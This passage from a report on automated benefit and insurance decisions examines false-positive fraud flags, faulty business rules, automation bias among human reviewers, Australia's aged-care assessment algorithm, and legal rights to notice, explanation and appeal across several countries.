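Only 190 of the 680 flagged claims, or 28 percent, are overpaid. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) found the same effect with COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. For violent crime, 47 percent of its flags would be right if 17.3 percent of defendants reoffended, but only 8 percent of its flags would be right if 2 percent did.

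A second check can help a great deal if it relies on different evidence. In the illustration, an independent and equally accurate check of the 680 flagged claims would leave 205 still flagged, and 88 percent of those would be overpaid.

The UK tax office, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), used Home Office travel records to find families receiving Child Benefit who had left the country. In a 2024 pilot, it also checked payroll tax data, which removed 12 percent of the matches before anyone opened an enquiry. Of the remaining enquiries, 61 percent found an ineligible claim, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC dropped the payroll check from the early stages when it extended the scheme in August 2025, Civil Service World reported in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*.

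HMRC then stopped payments to about 23,800 families. About 13,700 of them were entitled to the money, 9,600 were not, and 500 cases were unresolved, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The chair of the parliamentary committee that questioned HMRC called dropping the check a "costly error", and HMRC apologised and restored it, according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*.

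The missing check probably explains only part of the fall from 61 to 40 percent. Without the check, the pilot would have been right 54 percent of the time even if every match the check removed had belonged to an entitled family. The wider scheme may also have included weaker matches, such as people from Northern Ireland who flew home through airports in the Republic of Ireland.

HMRC estimated that the enquiries saved £60 million, less than half the £128 million it had first assumed for the year. It still put the return at 14 times the cost, according to the National Audit Office. A scheme can therefore pay for itself even when most of the payments it stops were correct.

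A British model that selects Housing Benefit claims for review also had better results in its pilot than in later use. In the pilot, two out of three of the high-risk claims that staff reviewed had the wrong amount. After three years of use, one in three did, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). Big Brother Watch is a campaign group, but it obtained the data from the Department for Work and Pensions. The drop does not prove that the model got worse, since earlier reviews may have left fewer errors to find.

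*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), a study of air passenger screening, argues that the public should know a system's false alarm rate. Claimants would benefit from knowing this too, but what happens after a flag matters as much. A review takes up a claimant's time, but a family may miss the rent if payments stop before the review.

### Scattered mistakes and faulty rules

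Suppose an agency gets 1,000 of 100,000 claims wrong. If tired clerks made the mistakes, some awards are too high and others too low, and each correction fixes one case. If a faulty rule made them, all 1,000 people probably have something in common, such as being paid fortnightly, and lose money in the same way. The faulty rule harms that group more, but its errors are easier to fix once someone understands the cause. VA could list about 5,600 burial claims to recheck because it knew which rule had been wrong and when, whereas there is no such list for scattered typing errors.

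Average accuracy can hide a faulty rule. Software that reads 19 kinds of field perfectly and always gets the twentieth wrong averages 95 percent, a higher score than software that reads every kind correctly 94 percent of the time. If the twentieth field is gross pay, the software with the higher score is useless. Lonkar therefore proposes a separate maximum error rate for each critical field, which good results on other fields cannot offset.

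Small audits can miss a rare fault. A random sample of 300 claims will miss a fault that affects 1 claim in 500 about 55 percent of the time (0.998^300 ≈ 0.55). An auditor who finds no errors in 300 claims can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 1 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 in 500 takes about 1,500 claims without an error, and Lonkar puts the number for 1 in 1,000 at 2,995. If errors cluster, as on Gurram's receipts, the auditor needs a larger sample.

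VA OIG designed its sample of 150 burial claims for error rates of at least 20 percent. That was enough to find the wrong transport refusals, which affected 32 percent of claims. Even a random sample of ten would have included an affected claim 98 percent of the time. But a random sample of 150 would miss a fault that affects 1 in 500 claims about three times in four.

Agencies can find rare faults by checking fewer files if they sample the groups that a rule treats differently. If a rule fails for everyone with two employers, ten such files will contain ten errors. Agencies can also run invented claims with known answers through the software before launch. Neither method helps if the people who choose the files or write the tests share the misunderstanding behind the rule. VA's staff and lawyers had both overlooked the scope of the new burial law, so a test claim written then would probably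 have had the wrong answer.

### How errors outlast the decision

An accurate record can mislead when it is used for another purpose. The Detail reported that HMRC treated some airline bookings as evidence of travel although nobody had taken the flights. One family had turned back after their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

Correcting an error in one agency's records may not be enough if a second agency has already copied it. If a benefits office misreads Dana's $480 as $840 and a housing office copies the figure, she may have to dispute the error with both offices. Similarly, a debt collector who receives only a name and an amount cannot tell whether the debt was calculated correctly. If the agency cancels the debt, it must also make sure that collection stops.

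Past decisions can carry errors into the next model. Suppose two groups of 1,000 claimants both make mistakes in 5 percent of claims, and staff check 100 people in one group and 200 in the other. They find about five mistakes in the first group and ten in the second. A model that treats every unchecked claim as correct will learn that the second group is twice as risky, and staff will then check that group even more often. Wrong findings that nobody appeals also become training examples. The Dutch benefits office ran this risk when it trained its model on applications that it had itself classed as correct or incorrect.

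### How long the faults lasted

The table dates each fault's discovery from the first documented warning, lawsuit, check or audit. Some faults had several causes, and the table lists only the main one.

| Case | Where the error began | Where someone could have stopped it | How it came to light | Time to discovery | Time until the practice stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana welfare | Intake: papers not matched to a case | Search of unmatched papers before refusal | Claimants' complaints and lawsuit | 5 months | About 2 years |
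| VA unidentifiable mail | Intake: staff missed identifying details | Supervisor's repeat search | Auditors' sample | Up to 8 years | Continuing in mid-2026 |
| VA burial transport refusals | Business rule: old law | Rule review before the law took effect | VA quality check | 2 months | 7 months |
| VA survivors' letters | Notice: incomplete template | Legal check of one letter | Analyst's defect report | 5 months or less | More than 5 years |
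| Tennessee Medicaid | Data transfer: missing category markers | Search of older data before ending cover | Enrollees' lawsuit | About 1 year | About 4 years, for the markers |
| Michigan unemployment | Business rule: mismatch treated as fraud | Reading claimants' replies | Staff warnings | Under 2 years | Under 2 years |
| Australia's Robodebt | Business rule: averaged income | Legal advice before launch | Government lawyers | Before launch | More than 4 years |
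| Dutch childcare benefit | Business rule: full repayment for small gaps | Case-by-case assessment | Government lawyer's advice | At the outset, in 2009 | About 10 years |
| UK Child Benefit | Data matching: bookings treated as departures | Payroll check before stopping payment | Problems during the rollout | Under 3 months | Under 3 months |

The longest delays mostly came after someone had raised the problem. In those cases, a better audit would have helped less than someone with the power and willingness to switch the software off.

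The unidentifiable mail is the main exception, because the veterans affected had no refusal to complain about and only a search of old packets exposed the errors. Errors of this kind are probably more common than the table suggests, since it includes only those that someone eventually found.

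## What human reviewers caught, missed and could not change

Most of the agencies and insurers in these cases employed people to work alongside the software, and these people handled many of the wrong decisions. A reviewer can correct a mistake only if she sees the source, such as the payslip or the patient's notes, as well as the fields that the software took from it. She also needs enough time to read the source, the authority to change the result, and an employer who does not penalise her for using that authority.

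### The four conditions in the cases

Human review is usually useless if the reviewer doesn't read the file or can't change the result. Cigna's doctors could pay a claim but signed refusals in batches without opening the files. In Michigan, employees followed the same logic trees as the software, so a missing reply meant fraud whatever the employee thought. Dutch staff read the file and could close a case, but once they found a small gap, the all-or-nothing rule determined the debt.

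Reviewers' authority is also of little use when staff lack the means to investigate. VA supervisors could refuse to certify a packet of mail as unidentifiable, but many of the claims assistants whose searches they checked had no telephone to call claimants.

The fourth condition is the hardest to document, because pressure on staff seldom leaves a record. Managers at the Dutch benefits office had a savings target, and a consultant urged Michigan's agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud. The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that it told employees to keep nursing stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. In each case the pressure worked against the claimant, though none of this proves that a particular reviewer approved a decision she thought was wrong.

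Staff caught errors when they could look across many cases and report what they found. A VA quality check found the mistaken refusals to pay burial transport costs within two months, and Michigan employees gave warnings before automatic fraud findings ended there.

### How aged-care answers become a funding class

Reviewers in Australia's home-care system for older people have direct access to applicants and time to question them, but almost no authority over the result. An assessor interviews each applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. An official told a Senate committee that this can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has assigned the level of support, which a second official, the assessment delegate,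 then approves.

The algorithm is a set of business rules, and the same answers always produce the same result. It uses three inputs: how well the person manages daily tasks, how far her needs are already met, and whether "compounding factors" make her case harder than others with similar scores. The criteria are in the Aged Care Rules (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). People with the lowest needs go to the Commonwealth Home Support Program (CHSP), and the others get one of eight classes of Support at Home funding, with class 8 for the highest needs.

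| Functional independence score | Needs-met score | Level without significant compounding factors | Level with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42–48 | Any | CHSP | CHSP |
| 35–41 | 31–36 | CHSP | CHSP |
| 35–41 | 0–30 | CHSP | Class 1 |
| 30–34 | 30–36 | Class 1 | Class 2 |
| 30–34 | 0–29 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| 25–29 | 28–36 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
| 25–29 | 0–27 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
| 0–24 | 29–36 | Class 5 | Class 6 |
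| 0–24 | 23–28 | Class 6 | Class 7 |
| 0–24 | 0–22 | Class 7 | Class 8 |

An applicant with a needs-met score of 20 and no significant compounding factors gets class 4 if her functional score is 25 and class 7 if it is 24. That one point might depend on how the assessor recorded a single answer about bathing. Any system of bands has cutoffs like this, and an experienced assessor's judgement would be most useful near them.

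The compounding factors come from questions about cognition and medical conditions, social life, continence, the person's carer, psychological health and frailty. The Rules list these groups of questions but leave the System Governor, who administers the scheme, to work out how to decide when the factors together are significant. A family with the published Rules and both scores could therefore narrow the result to two adjacent levels, but in most rows of the table they could not tell which was right.

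### Why assessors cannot replace the result

Guidance from May 2025 let assessors override the tool, but by November the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing had expressly forbidden this, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. The department's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) says the Rules define who belongs in each class, so approving a different class is "unlawful". When an official explained this to the Senate committee, Senator Pocock asked what the point of the delegate was.

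The software still has an override button. Assessors need it for some legitimate choices, such as the end-of-life pathway or residential care without home services, but it would also let them make the forbidden changes.

The department defends fixed rules as a way to keep individual discretion out of decisions and treat everyone fairly. This is a serious argument because two assessors may judge the same person differently, and an override helps only applicants whose assessor is willing to use it. But if a rule is wrong for a certain kind of applicant, it produces the same error for all of them.

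Since 29 June 2026, a delegate has been able to return a finished assessment once for the assessor to correct errors. The delegate can see the original and revised results, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. This helps if the assessor recorded an answer wrongly. If every answer is right and the class still seems unsafe, the assessor has nothing to correct, although she now has a reason to look again for answers that would raise the class.

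Aged Care Guide lists outcomes that appear to come from requests to review assessment decisions: 92 affirmed, 132 varied or set aside, 215 withdrawn and 102 without legal standing. If so, reviewers changed 59 percent of the 224 decisions they ruled on. As with appeals against insurers, this is not the error rate for all assessments. The changes may also reflect corrected answers, or involve decisions other than the funding class.

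In February 2026, independent MP Monique Ryan asked in Parliament whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The comparison with Robodebt is fair in that both lacked a human check. But unlike Robodebt's averaging, which had no legal basis, the aged-care criteria are themselves law, so an applicant presumably gains nothing by showing that the software followed them exactly.

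### What the Ombudsman found

In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that Robodebt's business rules reflected the law. The office was more critical of the aged-care tool, finding on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Public information did not adequately explain how answers produced results, and without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box".

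The department had also not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One called for a way to seek review, plain-language explanations and public business rules, and the other for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results.

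The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without accepting it and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases.

In its defence, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. Aged Care Guide had reported that the algorithm was never trialled before its launch. Both may be true, because building a formula from past assessments is different from testing the finished formula when nobody can override it. The Ombudsman objected that the tool and the law had changed since the trials.

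The Ombudsman did not assess whether the funding classes were clinically right, or estimate how many people got a wrong one. A critique in Aged Care Insite argues that error rates compound across the 11 validated instruments the IAT combines, which is too simple because some errors cancel out and others leave the person in the same band. Its stronger point is that no studies have examined how well integrated assessments predict the services people use and what happens to them. Clinicians could start by classifying a random sample of applicants without seeing the algorithm's answer, then following up the cases where the two disagree.

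Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight. Opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore assessors' power to override results, but they still lacked it at the time of the Ombudsman's report. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. An independent review of how the system sets funding classes and priorities should reach Parliament in the first half of that year.

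Australia has also had the reverse problem, in which the law required human judgement but the software did not allow for it. A 2022 change in the law required officials to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before cancelling a payment. Nobody updated the system, which went on cancelling payments automatically until July 2024, according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*. The two agencies responsible accepted the recommendations in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025). Likewise, restoring an aged-care assessor's authority in law would achieve little unless the department also changed its procedures.

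### Experiments on automation bias

Reviewers with the authority to correct errors may still miss them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubts. Some of the clearest experiments on it come from medicine.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Unlike many of the benefits staff, these doctors had the image in front of them and were free to disagree.

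Reviewers trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly divided 44 doctors who had completed a course on using AI. One group received correct advice from a language model on six written cases, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Average diagnostic accuracy was 85 percent in the first group and 73 percent in the second. The trial was small, and an agency would be unlikely to use software that was wrong half the time, so the result is weak evidence of how often agency staff would be misled.

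Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report more encouraging results from a setting closer to public administration. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, they describe three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants soon after the childcare benefit scandal. They found no evidence that participants followed an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. Deference to advice may therefore be a general habit, in which case replacing the software with a human adviser would not fix it.

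*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied real decisions by child-welfare call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the county's risk tool to show some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against the caller's account and other records. A Dutch employee who knew only that the model had picked a file had no comparable way to tell whether the model was wrong.

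### Green's argument and the replies

Ben Green argued against relying on human reviewers in his influential paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that they assume people can reliably judge when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence suggests they mostly cannot. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty tool look acceptable and helps agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

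Green proposed institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned form of human review works. It could adopt the tool only after its justification had received public review and democratic approval.

The Allegheny study is good evidence against his first claim. Workers with independent information can spot some bad scores, and an agency that removed their discretion would lose those corrections. But the study does not show that they would spot most errors, and few reviewers in the benefit cases had information that good.

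Another objection is that even if institutional review finds that an algorithm works well on average, an older Australian with an unusual illness may still get a wrong result and need somebody who can change it. Green's argument does not rule out such an override. He objects to using a human check to justify a tool that an agency has not properly tested, and a government could require both the testing and the override. Australia's aged-care system launched without the override and, judging by the Ombudsman's criticism of the trials, without enough testing of the version in use.

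His claim about responsibility fits several of the cases. Cigna could point to a doctor's signature on its refusals, and Michigan's contractors argued that employees had made most of the disputed decisions.

### Errors people make without the software

Clerks also make many mistakes, which is part of the case for automation. US Social Security staff can issue a "critical payment" when a recipient is in dire need or has not received a regular benefit. SSA OIG's *Employees Did not Accurately Process 38 Percent of Critical Payments* (2026) estimated from a random sample that the agency processed about 27,000 of these payments incorrectly in fiscal year 2023 and about 44,000 correctly.

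The 38 percent error rate applies to critical payments, which deal with special situations, so it does not describe ordinary benefits. About 8,100 of the more than 28,000 errors led to wrong payments, worth $12 million in total. Others left mistakes such as a wrong total on an annual benefit statement. The auditors recommended clearer guidance and stronger system controls, so better software might have prevented some of these errors.

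To find out whether people or software do better, an agency has to compare them on the same cases and check both against the law. In VA's hypertension project, people made most of their wrong decisions by following faulty guidance.

### Comparing designs for review

The number of cases reviewed is a poor measure of protection, as an invented example shows. Suppose software refuses 2,000 of 10,000 cases, and that 200 of the refusals and 300 of the awards are wrong. Suppose also that staff who only glance at the result correct 30 percent of the errors in the cases they review, while staff who open the documents correct 90 percent. Glancing at all 10,000 cases corrects 150 errors. Opening the documents for only the 2,000 refusals corrects 180, all of them wrongful refusals.

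The evidence that human review works as a check on every case is weak when staff see the software's answer first. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses came mostly in tasks that involved making a decision, as claims review does. Where people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination did better than either.

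Good evidence supports having people check only low-confidence cases to catch misread documents, at least on familiar forms such as the Bangladeshi land registers. But the confidence score measures only how likely the software is to have read the document correctly, not whether the rule is right. This check would not have sent any Robodebt calculation to a person, because the software had the correct annual total.

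In a blind second reading, the reviewer reaches an answer before seeing the software's. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested a version of this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether its advice was right or wrong, and they took no longer over the task. The method therefore makes reviewers more independent but not necessarily more accurate.

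For an agency, the main benefit would be a list of disagreements showing which files need a third look. But somebody has to read each file in full, which the agency may be able to afford only for a sample or for cases involving large sums. VA's rule that a supervisor must repeat the search for a claimant resembles a second reading, but the supervisor knew that a colleague had already certified the packet, and about a fifth of the final certifications were still wrong.

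In these cases, random audits have been the best way to reveal how often a system fails. VA's auditors found missing transport payments by comparing the original files with the law, whereas VA's own checklist for automated decisions mostly tested whether the software had followed its rules. But an audit directly corrects only the cases in its sample, and everyone else waits until the agency acts on the findings.

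When only people can refuse claims, staff time goes to the claimants most likely to be harmed by a mistake. VA's software for survivors' compensation works this way, and the WISeR trial in Medicare requires a clinician to review every refusal. Neither program has produced a comparison with other designs on the same claims. The software can still pay the wrong amount, as VA's did in 9 of the 160 sampled grants.

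VA's burial software made no decision on transport in about 4,700 claims. A rule requiring human review only of refusals would have sent none of them to a person, because the software had refused nothing. The rule would also miss an Australian applicant who gets class 4 when her needs call for class 7, because she has received an award. To protect claimants like these, the rule would have to cover partial awards and requests that the software never answered.

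## Notice, reasons and appeal: what courts and legislators have required

People affected by an automated decision may be the only ones able to notice a mistake, such as an older Australian placed in too low a funding class or a family whose transport claim VA's software missed. They know what they earn, who lives with them and which papers they sent, but they can compare those facts with the agency's version only if the agency shows it to them. Much of the law on automated decisions concerns how much the agency has to show.

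### Two letters for one refusal

Suppose Dana has been receiving her $560 a month, and at the yearly renewal the software treats her two-week payslip as one week's pay. It calculates earnings of $2,080 a month ($480 × 52 ÷ 12) and refuses to renew the benefit. The agency could send this letter:

> We have refused your renewal application. Reason 214: your income is over the limit. If you disagree, you may appeal. See our website for details.

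Dana knows that her payslip was correct, so she may conclude that the limit has changed. A usable letter about the same refusal would look more like this:

> We will stop your income support on 1 August. Software made this decision, and no member of staff has checked it. We read gross pay of $480 on the payslip you uploaded on 20 June and treated it as one week's pay, which gives earnings of $2,080 a month. The receipt you uploaded the same day gave us your rent of $600 a month. Regulation 12 sets your award at $1,000 plus your rent, minus your earnings. For you, that is $1,000 + $600 − $2,080, which is less than zero. With this rent, you would qualify if you earned less than $1,600 a month. If a figure is wrong, you can tell us by 31 July, online, by post or by phone. You do not need to resend the payslip or receipt. We accept late appeals for a good reason, such as not receiving this letter.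 If you appeal by 31 July, we will keep paying you $560 a month until we decide. If you lose, we may ask you to repay that money.

Dana can find the mistake in the words "one week's pay" without knowing any law. Because the letter gives both the value and the document it came from, she can also tell what kind of mistake it is. If the letter had listed her gross pay as $840, she would know that the software had misread the payslip. Here it read $480 correctly but applied a wrong rule, so sending a clearer scan would not help.

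The same format works for a missing document. A line such as "Rent: $0, because we have no rent receipt from you" would have given Indiana's claimants the facts about their own cases that the state's Supreme Court required in *Perdue v. Gargano*. The line about late appeals covers a right that Tennessee unlawfully left out of its letters, according to *A.M.C. v. Smith*.

Continued payment matters because winning an appeal in October doesn't help a claimant pay the rent in August. The warning about repayment will deter some people with good cases, but leaving it out would leave those who lose with a debt they did not expect.

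### The US test: Mathews v. Eldridge

The US Supreme Court set the general test for how much procedure a government owes in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the case in which it declined to extend *Goldberg v. Kelly* to disability benefits. George Eldridge lost his payments after officials reviewed a questionnaire he had filled in and reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. He argued that they owed him a hearing first. The Court weighed three things:

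- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Eldridge lost. Disability benefits are not based on financial need, so the Court thought losing them was less likely to leave someone destitute than losing welfare. It also considered medical reports a more reliable basis for a decision than the disputed facts common in welfare cases, and it expected hearings for everyone to be expensive. But the procedure it approved was much better than Michigan's. Before the payments stopped, officials sent Eldridge a tentative decision with their reasons, and the rules let him read his file and answer in writing.

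Dana's private interest is strong because she needs the money for rent and food. The risk of error depends on the kind of failure. Printing the figures in the letter helps when a figure is wrong, but neither printed figures nor a hearing would have helped the Dutch parents while officials had to apply the all-or-nothing rule.

Some safeguards cost much more than others. Suppose an agency stops 10,000 awards a year and 800 of those decisions are wrong. Rewriting the letter template costs $300,000 once, and 300 people spot a mistake they would otherwise have missed. If each of them keeps $560 a month for six months, the new letter protects about $1 million in benefits in its first year. Holding a hearing in all 10,000 cases, at $400 each, costs $4 million every year and protects about $2.7 million even if it corrects all 800 errors. Judges do not apply the test this literally, and money does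 not capture the full harm of an eviction. But these invented figures illustrate why better letters are easier to win than hearings.

The test suits automated decisions less well in one respect, because the Court judged procedures by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". A low average error rate can hide a faulty rule, so a court might approve software that is wrong for nearly everyone with two employers. Claimants' lawyers would do better to present such a group as a separate class with its own error rate.

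Due process also binds only governments. Someone whose private insurer refuses a claim has to rely on the policy and on insurance law.

### European Union: a decision, a score and an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A benefits agency will normally need a law authorising such decisions.

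The EU's top court, the CJEU (2023), made it harder for organisations to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a person sign at the end. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

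The German court hearing her case saw that this left her without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the lender's decision and the lender could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, banks refused the loan almost every time the score was low. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the affected person never invokes it.

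It is less clear how this would apply to the Dutch childcare model. Its scores determined which files staff opened, and staff then cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of them, well short of "almost all". But new applicants with high scores also had to wait for their money, and for a poor family that delay alone could be a significant effect.

In February 2025, the CJEU considered what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the judgment, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her indicated very good credit, although its actual profiling had led to the refusal. The firm also told her that certain personal characteristics had "equal weighting", a claim she could not check.

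An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over the data and formula behind a woman's score, the value it had given her for each factor and the ranges that produced each value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could test whether the explanation was true.

The CJEU chose a standard closer to Dana's usable letter. According to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data, as with Dana's $1,600 figure.

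### Spain: the source code

Experts can use source code to test a program on behalf of all claimants, though a single claimant can do little with it. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio, a transparency organisation, access to the source code of BOSCO, which checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio had asked for the code because it believed that BOSCO was refusing people who qualified. The government objected that disclosure would infringe intellectual property and endanger security, and the lower courts had agreed.

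With the code, Civio can run invented households through the rules and compare the results with the law. Such a test could have exposed Robodebt's averaging within hours, but it would not have exposed Tennessee's missing category markers. Those errors were in the data, so access to code does not replace an audit of real files.

### The EU's AI Act and the UK's retreat

The EU's AI Act regulates systems before anyone complains about them. An annex lists high-risk uses, including AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services. The entry for life and health insurance covers "risk assessment and pricing", according to the contents list of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). That wording does not obviously cover tools for refusing claims, so a European equivalent of Cigna's system might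 fall outside the entry.

Putting a person in the process does not remove a system from the high-risk class, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Act is stricter on this point than the GDPR, where a meaningful human decision can keep Article 22 from applying. However, the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which would rule out Robodebt's income averaging and probably Michigan's logic trees. Among the public benefit cases, the Dutch risk model is the clearest candidate for coverage because it was trained on past applications.

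The obligations also do not apply yet. An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules for the listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030, a date set by the original Act and still listed in McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*.

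Britain has moved the other way. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 largely removed the general ban on solely automated decisions from 5 February 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025*. Organisations can rely on the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, but must let people object, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. The Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* had pointed out that the ban would remain only for decisions using "special category" data, which includes health data.

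Dana would therefore keep the stricter, older protection if the decision used her doctor's letter, but not if it was based on her payslip and rent receipt. The change probably matters more for insurers and lenders than for benefits agencies, which could already rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law.

### Australia: recommendations without a law

The Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended review routes, plain-language explanations and published business rules. It also recommended that staff not start or continue recovering a debt while it is under review or in dispute, unless a law expressly allows otherwise, and that recipients have ample opportunity to challenge a proposed debt before it goes to collection. These limits on debt recovery would probably have helped the people who lost tax refunds to Robodebt more than any explanation.

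More than three years later, no general law exists. The government consulted the public on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 it announced that the Attorney-General would develop a framework for federal agencies, but the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* includes no date or commitment to legislate.

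A smaller duty begins on 10 December 2026. Agencies and companies that use personal information in automated decisions that could affect people's rights or interests must describe this in their privacy policies, according to the privacy regulator's *Consultation on Guidance for Transparency in Automated Decision Making* (OAIC). Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that at least 23 federal agencies were using automated decisions and only four disclosed it on their websites, so the new duty should improve disclosure. But a privacy policy lists kinds of data and decisions, so a claimant could not learn from it that software had decided her own case. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025), which drafts federal bills, advises agencies to write a duty to notify each person into any law that permits automation.

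Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. It would require disclosure of where agencies use automation, human oversight with the power to override high-risk decisions, and a fast right to review (Chaney, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). It would also create a public register overseen by the Ombudsman. The bill's main advantage over the government's existing AI policy is that it covers fixed rules as well as AI. Chaney points out in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026) that the existing policy misses most automated decisions, including Robodebt's. The bill needs the government's support to pass.

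Chaney's paper also notes that, on appeal, aged care reviewers can reassess the person and re-enter the answers, but they cannot make the decision again. The paper expects the same in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), where even the tribunal could only send the person back for another assessment. A review can take up to 90 days, and if the formula is wrong for that person, it may only produce the same result.

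Chaney objects that the government's planned fix for aged care applies only to results that are "clearly incorrect". Patricia Sparrow of the Council on the Ageing wants people to have access to "a real person with authority to review and change" a decision, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026).

### Why silence is not consent

These rights depend on people using them, and few do. In the Netherlands, people objected in about 4 percent of the cases that the risk model selected. An agency can take this to mean that people accepted the result in the other 96 percent of cases.

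Michigan provides the best evidence against this reading, because its unemployment agency eventually reversed 70 percent of the fraud penalties that nobody had appealed.

People who do not appeal may also be those who most need the money. Indiana's automation tended to cut off the needier recipients at renewal. Someone who cannot complete a renewal form is unlikely to manage an appeal, though the Indiana study did not measure appeals.

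Appeal figures, including insurers' reversal rates, are a poor guide to accuracy because they can overstate or understate errors. In *Eldridge*, the two sides cited reversal rates of 58.6 percent and 3.3 percent for the same system, because one counted only appealed decisions and the other counted all decisions. The Court responded that bare statistics rarely measure the fairness of a process.

A successful appeal corrects only one case, as with the tribunal rulings against Robodebt. The Royal Commission recommended a system to alert senior officials to first-level rulings that raise significant legal or policy issues. But the officials who ran Robodebt already had legal advice against it, so a lack of information was not their problem.

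A group action can cover people who never complained. Most of the Floridians due new letters, for example, had presumably never sued or appealed. The agency also cannot end a group action by dropping one claimant's debt, as Australia's government tried to do in *Masterton*. But group actions can be slow, as in Tennessee, and they are limited by rules on who may join, which kept the Michigan case *Cahoo* to a few claimants.

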